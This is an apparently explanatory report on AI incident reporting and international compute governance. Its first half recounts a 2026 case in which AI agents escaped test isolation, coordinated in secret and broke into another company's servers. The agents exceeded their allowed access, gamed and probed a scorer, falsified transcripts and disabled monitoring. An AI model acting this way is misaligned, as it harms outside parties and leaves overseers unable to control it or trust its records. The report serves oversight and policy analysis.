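An AI regulator can still borrow part of the method. Investigators can list which safeguards failed in an incident and which held, without assigning probabilities to them. The list would help to rank incidents and show what to repair, though it wouldn't show how close an incident came to a catastrophe.

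### What OpenAI's agents did

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym. It had reduced the models' usual safeguards to find out what they could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the exercises, and some may have been impossible.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were stuck on such exercises found ways to contact one another and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own commands on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried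 out most of the attack, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

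The investigation also changed the explanation of the agents' motive. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) had said that the models wanted the solutions to the exercises. METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would also check their method. OpenAI had not included that check, so attacking another company could not have improved their score.

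Identifying the agents' motive correctly matters because it affects the remedy. If a company thinks its agents are stealing answers, it might hide the answers more carefully, which would not have helped here. In its later account, OpenAI instead stresses that agents need a safe way to give up on an impossible task. A report filed within days may therefore have to leave the cause undetermined.

METR's account also has limits. The researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and they looked mostly at 7 to 13 July. Their remit did not cover the earlier incidents in training or a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

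### Ten weeks from first sign to disclosure

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and notices forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload an internal service, and security staff start to repair it |
| 8 July | With the service rebuilt, agents set up a new message board |
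| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has broken in |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to discover what its agents have been doing |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

The events in May were leading indicators of the attack. They came about six weeks before it, and somebody at OpenAI saw them. The people who repaired the service in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance, so they allowed the tests to resume.

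By then, the agents had got around their isolation from one another and from the internet, and OpenAI's system for escalating concerns had failed. OpenAI used software to monitor its models' reasoning in many other settings, but not in these tests. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that the current version of that software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Hugging Face's staff and AI agents detected and stopped the activity on its servers.

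### How OpenAI responded

The response was much faster than the detection. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that ran its models' actions during training, then restored it with extra restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and moved staff to security and safety work. It also deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack. (The restriction on Astra in August was a separate decision, prompted by that model's hacking skills.)

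OpenAI now requires monitoring of the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. It has also promised clearer rules about who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", but no law or published threshold had specified these responses in advance. It chose them after an embarrassing attack on another company. Two weeks earlier, when the only visible damage was to its own systems, it had repaired the fault and carried on. A regime based on incidents would need to specify what happens after smaller events like that one, when people have less reason to stop.

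### What the reporting rules required

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the EU had made incident reports compulsory for general-purpose AI. The EU rule applies to models with systemic risk. Their developers must document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible remedies, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The EU's code of practice turns this into specific deadlines for a first report, and American states have set their own:

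| Rule | The clock starts when the company | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, disruption of critical infrastructure | Learns that its model was involved | 2 days |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | Learns that its model was involved | 5 days |
| EU code, death | Learns that its model was involved | 10 days |
| EU code, other serious harm | Learns that its model was involved | 15 days |
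| California | Discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, from 2027 | Determines that an incident has occurred | 72 hours |

These deadlines all start when a company identifies an incident, which can be well after it began. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have ended on 25 July, two weeks after the attack began. If its staff had taken another month to find the link, the deadline would also have been a month later. A company that monitors its models poorly therefore gets more time to report, so deadlines do little without a separate duty to look for incidents.

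Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the July break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI informed the AI Office, but the office could not have fined the company in July for failing to report, because it gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August.

Two features of the July case made the Act easier to apply. The Act regulates models that companies put on the EU market, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, took part in the attack. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a better argument that it didn't have to report the incident. The attack also harmed another company. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or serious damage to property, so it is much less clear that the Act covers an escape that harms nobody outside the developer.

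California's law has a narrower definition. It covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, with its threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

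California's AI law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The first three categories of reportable incident clearly don't apply, but the fourth, which covers deception of the developer, is closer. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it checked, all on a small scale, in case the scorer read them. The exercises were designed to provoke hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The developer is the first to judge whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

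New York's and Illinois's laws don't take effect until January 2027, so neither applied. A shorter deadline like New York's would have made no difference, because the event didn't meet the definition.

California's definition of an incident is unusually narrow compared with the nuclear program's, which counts events with a one-in-a-million chance of leading to core damage. Three of California's four categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and only the fourth can cover a near miss. A law meant to provide early warning would also cover escapes like the one in May, perhaps with a short form and a longer deadline so that companies could easily file many reports.

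### Under-reporting

California alleges in a complaint, Xinhua reports, that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has tested the claim, and the two totals may be based on different definitions of an incident.

The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic has reported agents escaping isolation to cheat on tasks. METR wants companies to log such events systematically and investigate the worst ones, preferably with independent researchers conducting or at least reviewing the investigations. Until companies keep comparable logs, a company may have the most published incidents just because it is the most open about them.

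Even an honest company can miss incidents. The Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents used inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. An agent that does this may leave the company no record of an incident to report. Staged sabotage tests, one of the metrics Chan and colleagues proposed, would also help with this problem.

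Outsiders also depend heavily on victims outside the company to report incidents. Hugging Face noticed the attack and announced it five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. The activity in May had no such victim. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and nobody outside the company was in a position to notice. Incidents of this kind may be the most relevant to a loss of human control, because they involve the systems a company uses to build and supervise its models.

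### Why a rising count can mislead

On 28 July, OpenAI said that besides the main attack it had found a few cases in which its models had used exposed login details on other public services. It counted four accounts in the Hugging Face incident and a few more in other tests. It later gave investigators a total of more than 80 incidents. That total covers a broader kind of event, and OpenAI was still searching its records, so much of the increase could reflect the search rather than a change in how often agents misbehaved.

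Suppose a company's agents escape their test environments 100 times in the spring and 60 times in the autumn. If the company detects 20 percent of the escapes in the spring and 70 percent in the autumn, its count rises from 20 to 42 even though the true number has fallen by 40 percent. A regulator who punished the company for the increase would discourage the better monitoring that caused it.

Agents are also doing more work. OpenAI's agents did fewer workdays than its human researchers before June, but 3.1 times as many by mid-August. If incidents had doubled over that period and the number of researchers had stayed about the same, incidents per agent-workday would have fallen. The raw count is still useful for judging the total danger, because more agents create more chances for a disaster, but the rate is better evidence of whether the agents themselves are becoming safer.

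The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission can test its yearly count of precursors for a trend because both its fleet of reactors and its reporting criteria change slowly. AI companies could come closer to testing for trends by applying the same monitor to old and new records. OpenAI did something similar when it analysed a whole training run that contributed to the research model. It found that severe cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, became more frequent as training went on. That result doesn't depend on how closely anyone watched the run at the time.

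A useful log would record when each incident happened, when and how the company discovered it, and which version of the monitoring was running. The time between an incident and its discovery would itself be an indicator. The first message between agents was sent about two weeks before anyone at OpenAI is known to have noticed such activity, and ten weeks before the public heard about any of it.

### The lawsuit and the cost of disclosure

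A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September, subpoenaed the company at the end of that month, and sued it on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to answer detailed questions about the other incidents. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports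 and stronger safeguards since July.

Bonta brought the case under the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws, which don't depend on SB 53's definition of an incident but don't produce regular reports either. The state is seeking $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation of the unfair competition law. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court could count violations differently, but the state's demands that the company change its practices and give up any profits it made from them probably matter more.

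The lawsuit could make companies more careful, but it could also make them disclose less. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's publications as evidence, including its October report that agents could disable monitoring. METR worried that its investigation might similarly discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It wrote that this concern had influenced some drafting and editing decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

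The EU tries to reduce this problem by making clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A stronger rule would protect companies from having a prompt and accurate report used against them, and penalise those that conceal an incident. The protection shouldn't extend to the underlying negligence, or a company could excuse any failure by reporting it.

Compulsory investigations would depend less on a company's willingness to talk. In September Bonta and other attorneys general asked Congress for government-led incident response with broad powers, direct access to companies' records and published findings. Investigators with those powers wouldn't have needed OpenAI's invitation, and they could have started with the messages from May instead of the week of the attack.

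## Proposals to track chips and data centres across borders

California could investigate and sue OpenAI because the company operates there, but no government has that power over an AI developer in a rival country. Most proposals for international monitoring therefore start with advanced chips and the data centres that house them, which are easier to count than research projects.

A few factories make nearly all of the best AI chips. They depend on a few suppliers for fast memory and for the lithography machines that print the circuits, as Barnett explains in *The Closing Window* (2026). Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, whose power lines and cooling equipment are hard to hide.

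Tracking chips can give early warning, because a developer needs them before it can train a model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run the finished model, so once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to look for far smaller systems. The developer also can't prove that it has deleted the model, since training leaves copies of the weights on many chips. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

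### A register, a limit and inspectors

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button", a system that could stop training runs above a set size anywhere in the world. Most of them are independent researchers, and one belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development.

Chipmakers would tell an international body how many advanced chips they make, what the chips can do and who buys them. Each chip would receive a cryptographic identifier at the factory, and a central register would record its owner, location, declared purpose and every later transfer. The body would also track lithography machines and other essential equipment, to make secret factories harder to set up. Countries would declare their data centres, and cloud companies would check who was renting large amounts of compute and what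 for.

The proposal does not set a specific limit on training, but gives 10²⁵ operations, the European figure, as an example. One way to enforce a limit is offline licensing, in which a chip counts its own operations and stops, or slows down severely, when it has used up its licence. The owner then needs a new licence, which can arrive on a physical device if the chip has no internet connection. Al Ramiah and colleagues think chipmakers could add this to existing chips within about a year through a software update, but a well-funded attacker might get around it. A sealed, tamper-resistant version needs several more years of research.

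Licensing each chip for a fixed number of operations does not by itself limit the size of a training run, because a developer can use many chips together. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in training, and is licensed for 10²¹ operations. It can run for about 29 days. In that time 10,000 such chips could together do 10²⁵ operations. To limit the training run, the licensing body would also have to know which chips were working together.

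Auditors would visit large data centres and check the register against the chips and their usage logs. They could arrive without notice, and a government that suspected another of exceeding the limit could request an inspection, as it can under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the inspectors found a violation, governments could seize the chips, fine the owner or refuse new licences. They could also cut the offender off from lithography machines, chip-design software and updates. The international body might have no formal power over states, so these penalties would depend on the chipmaking countries acting together.

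### Adjusting the limit with capability tests

Al Ramiah and colleagues reject tests for dangerous capabilities as the main trigger, because nobody can write a test for a danger they have not thought of. They would use broad tests of general ability to decide when the compute limit is out of date. If a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than any earlier model needed, an expert panel can lower the limit.

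Al Ramiah and colleagues give no formula, but the simplest version would work as follows. The limit is 10²⁵ operations, and the best models trained within it score 70 on a broad set of tests. If a developer reaches 70 a year later with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, the panel has to cut the limit by a factor of four, to 2.5 × 10²⁴, to keep models at roughly that level. Al Ramiah and colleagues also want a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. A margin of two would lower the limit to 1.25 × 10²⁴.

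The panel could respond only to improvements it knew about, so a developer that kept a better training method secret could train a much stronger model under the old limit. The tests would also need a standard inference budget to keep scores comparable. The panel would still have to choose the first limit, which requires judging how capable a model can be before it is too dangerous.

### What nuclear inspectors can count

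The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accounts for nuclear material by weight. Its inspectors take the amount at a site at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what is there. The agency defines a "significant quantity" as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, because it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb with that much. Its traditional goal is to detect the loss of a significant quantity within about a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon, and within three months if it is in spent fuel.

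Inspectors could keep accounts of chips as they do of plutonium. Chips are easier to count in some respects because they have serial numbers. Plutonium has to be weighed, always with some error, and small amounts of it stick to pipes.

They could also work out a significant quantity. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 800 chips running for a year would reach 10²⁵ operations. Suppose 800 of a data centre's 80,000 chips, or 1 percent, have disappeared. Inspectors who look for 300 serial numbers chosen at random have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one chip missing. Reaching the limit in a month would take about 9,600 chips, but the loss of 12 percent of the site's chips would be much easier to notice.

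Nuclear inspectors can also catch governments that hide their activities. The IAEA found undeclared enrichment facilities in Iran in the early 2000s and discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s. Detection did not stop North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and later built nuclear weapons. Even so, 191 states have joined the treaty, partly because it offers access to peaceful nuclear technology in return. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a similar bargain could work for AI.

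An inventory of chips would tell inspectors less than an inventory of plutonium does. Inspectors who find all the plutonium where it should be know that nobody has put it in a bomb, but if they find all 80,000 chips, they still don't know whether the chips were used over the past year to serve customers or to train a prohibited model. To find out, they would also have to audit the workloads.

Hidden data centres are also harder to identify than hidden enrichment plants, because uranium enrichment can leave traces that inspectors pick up by wiping surfaces, while computing leaves no chemical residue. Inspectors have watched states destroy virtually all declared chemical weapons stockpiles, but nobody can yet verify that a state has deleted a model.

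The politics also differ from those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which mainly restricts countries without nuclear weapons and allows five countries to keep theirs for the time being. A limit on training would restrict the leading countries, the United States and China, most of all. The START treaties are a closer precedent for that part of the problem, because the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, used them to limit their own nuclear arsenals and inspect each other's.

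### How the window could close

The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends mostly on physics, but the number of chips needed to train a given model keeps falling as algorithms improve. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The difference matters enormously for inspectors. If it takes 800 chips a year to train a model today, the same model would later need:

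| Yearly fall in compute | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 267 chips | 89 chips |
| Factor of 60 | 13 chips | Less than one chip |

In the data centre with 80,000 chips, inspectors looking for 89 missing ones would have to check about 2,700 serial numbers, instead of 300, for the same 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The bottom row is probably too pessimistic, since one chip doesn't have enough memory to train a large model and some improvements work only at large scale. But if a dangerous model did fit on one consumer chip, counting chips would no longer help.

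Distributed training creates a similar difficulty even when total compute does not fall. Several clusters, each too small to attract attention, split a training run and exchange their results over a network. The main obstacle has been how much data they must exchange. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research from 2025 that cut the necessary bandwidth by a factor of about 100 with comparable results. They conclude that limits on how chips are connected may soon do little good by themselves.

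Barnett suggests that governments could cap the total memory of unmonitored clusters or lower the size at which monitoring begins. Barnett also suggests that internet providers could look for signs of a distributed training run in their traffic, though a competent adversary might disguise them, and that intelligence agencies could search for such projects directly. Each of these measures would affect more people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. For example, lowering a rule's threshold from 10,000 chips to 16 would extend it from a few dozen organisations or so to many universities and small companies.

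Barnett thinks governments would also have to restrict research that makes training more efficient if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. Officials could keep track of the leading researchers and regularly interview them about their work. Fairly few people can advance the frontier at present, so officials might notice if they disappeared into a secret programme. Monitoring researchers will achieve much less if AI systems can do the research themselves.

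Barnett classifies these changes by how easily governments could reverse them. A state that refuses inspections can later accept them, but it is difficult to recover chips that have spread widely and almost impossible to eliminate knowledge of a better algorithm. Nobody knows where the points of no return are, so he recommends that governments act early. They would find and record existing stockpiles of chips, require location tracking in new ones, and keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections later. They would also fund tools for monitoring chips and exchange information with rivals about large data centres.

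This argument for acting early rests on the value of keeping an option open, so it doesn't require a probability of catastrophe. That value depends on how likely governments are to want to use the option, and a sceptic who thinks they never will has little reason to support keeping it open. Barnett calls the present cost relatively small, which seems fair for a list of large data centres but less so for restrictions on who may buy chips or chipmaking machines.

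Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of the white paper's mechanisms from earlier work at Barnett's institute, so its proposals are not independent of Barnett's. The institute favours an international halt to the development of more advanced AI.

### Export controls and chip location

No international register of AI chips exists. The closest equivalent is the American system of export controls, which restricts who may buy chips but provides little information about how buyers use them. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the United States allows sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, though Nvidia has stopped selling them there. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in early December that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

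The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. The House's final version includes three bills on chips, and Congress was on track to pass them within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure removed from the defence bill.

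| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad |
| Chip Security Act | Have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking machines, and give allies 150 days to align their rules |

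The Chip Security Act is the proposal closest to a register. As drafted in November, it would let officials choose among inspections, statements from companies, and signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

A signal's travel time can show roughly where a chip is, because nothing travels faster than light. Suppose a trusted server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and receives a reply that only that chip could have produced. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may have been busy.

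The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia has since said it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track their processors for government audits, which weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible.

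*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out weaknesses in the version that a House committee passed in March. That version allowed "periodic" inspections without requiring surprise ones, and it gave officials up to a year to introduce the tracking. Rehman has no legal training, and the final text may differ, but inspections are clearly weaker if an owner with something to hide can prepare for them.

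Even if the act works perfectly, it will only help the United States track its exports. It would not cover American data centres, which hold most AI chips, so it offers China no assurance about American training. In July, Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A shared register would need data from China, and the bills probably make China less likely to supply it in the short term. But they would create tracking technology that a later agreement could use.

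### Estimates from satellites and power use

Outsiders can already estimate the size of large data centres without anybody's permission. Epoch AI, for example, tracks some of the biggest with satellite images and building permits. Analysts can estimate how much power a site can use from its electrical and cooling equipment, then use that figure to estimate its computing capacity.

A site that draws 100 megawatts can run about 71,000 H100s if each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, uses 1.4 kilowatts. At the speed assumed above, those chips would take about 40 days to do 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold. The estimate depends heavily on the type of chip, since newer ones do more arithmetic for the same power. It also can't show whether the site is training a model or serving customers.

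The method also works only for large sites. The 800 chips that could reach 10²⁵ operations in a year would draw about 1.1 megawatts, which would not stand out in an industrial area. Barnett thinks satellite images, power records and purchase records can partly replace inspections at sensitive sites. They are most useful for showing that a country has no undeclared giant data centre, but a regime that keeps lowering its limit would soon need to find much smaller ones.

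### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems and that nations should urgently agree on this principle, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants to use it to reach an agreement called the Manchester Compact.

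The compact would call for incident reports, independent safety checks and the ability for people to intervene in AI systems, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The case for it rests partly on a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

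Those elements resemble the duties in the European and American laws, and would depend on each government to supervise its own companies. None of them requires a register of chips or a limit on training. The G20 includes the United States and China, so it could be a useful place to start negotiating something stronger. But Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, is not a member, and a register could hardly work without it.

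### Objections and replies

Governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors into sensitive sites, especially military data centres and secret research programmes. Barnett replies that the START treaties allowed intrusive inspections despite deep distrust, and that leaders might accept them again if the alternative were a race to catastrophe. START is an encouraging precedent, but its inspectors could count missiles without learning much about how they worked. Inspectors checking what a chip is computing might see military plans or a company's best ideas. As a last resort, states that trusted no monitoring method could switch off their chips and let rivals confirm that the chips had no power. This would reveal very little but give up all their benefits.

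The privacy risk depends on what is monitored. Counting chips in large data centres reveals almost nothing about ordinary users. Identity checks for large cloud customers affect relatively few people, but records of individual queries could expose anyone who uses AI. Ansari notes that monitoring compute raises privacy problems even when it is technically feasible, and that these problems are more acute for running models than for training them. A high threshold for monitoring is therefore a good answer to the privacy objection today, but it becomes a weaker answer each time better algorithms force officials to lower the threshold.

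The proposals would also be expensive for companies and countries. Chipmakers produce millions of AI chips a year, and poorer countries would need help to pay for inspections. Stricter trade rules could be expensive for Nvidia, which made $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips to China in one recent quarter, and for the Dutch company ASML, which expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Barnett would limit the losses from a halt by letting people keep using existing models. Sampling makes inspections cheaper, as in the example of 300 serial numbers. The largest loss would be the delay to any benefits the forbidden models might have brought, which nobody can estimate without forecasting what those models would be able to do.

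A body that can refuse to renew chip licences could shut down a large part of a country's economy. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose publishing the designs of the security hardware so that every country could check them, and suggest that releasing a model might require joint approval from several parties. Requiring joint approval for licences as well would stop one government from seizing control, but it could let either the United States or China block the other's chips by withholding consent.

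Barnett's recommendations could also concentrate power in companies. He would limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and have them rent computing from large cloud companies, because a few big sites are easier to monitor. But several of the largest cloud companies also develop frontier models, and he lists the growing political influence of AI companies among the threats to any future restraint. Governments could require cloud companies to rent to competitors on equal terms, but a start-up or a small country would still depend on a rival for computing.
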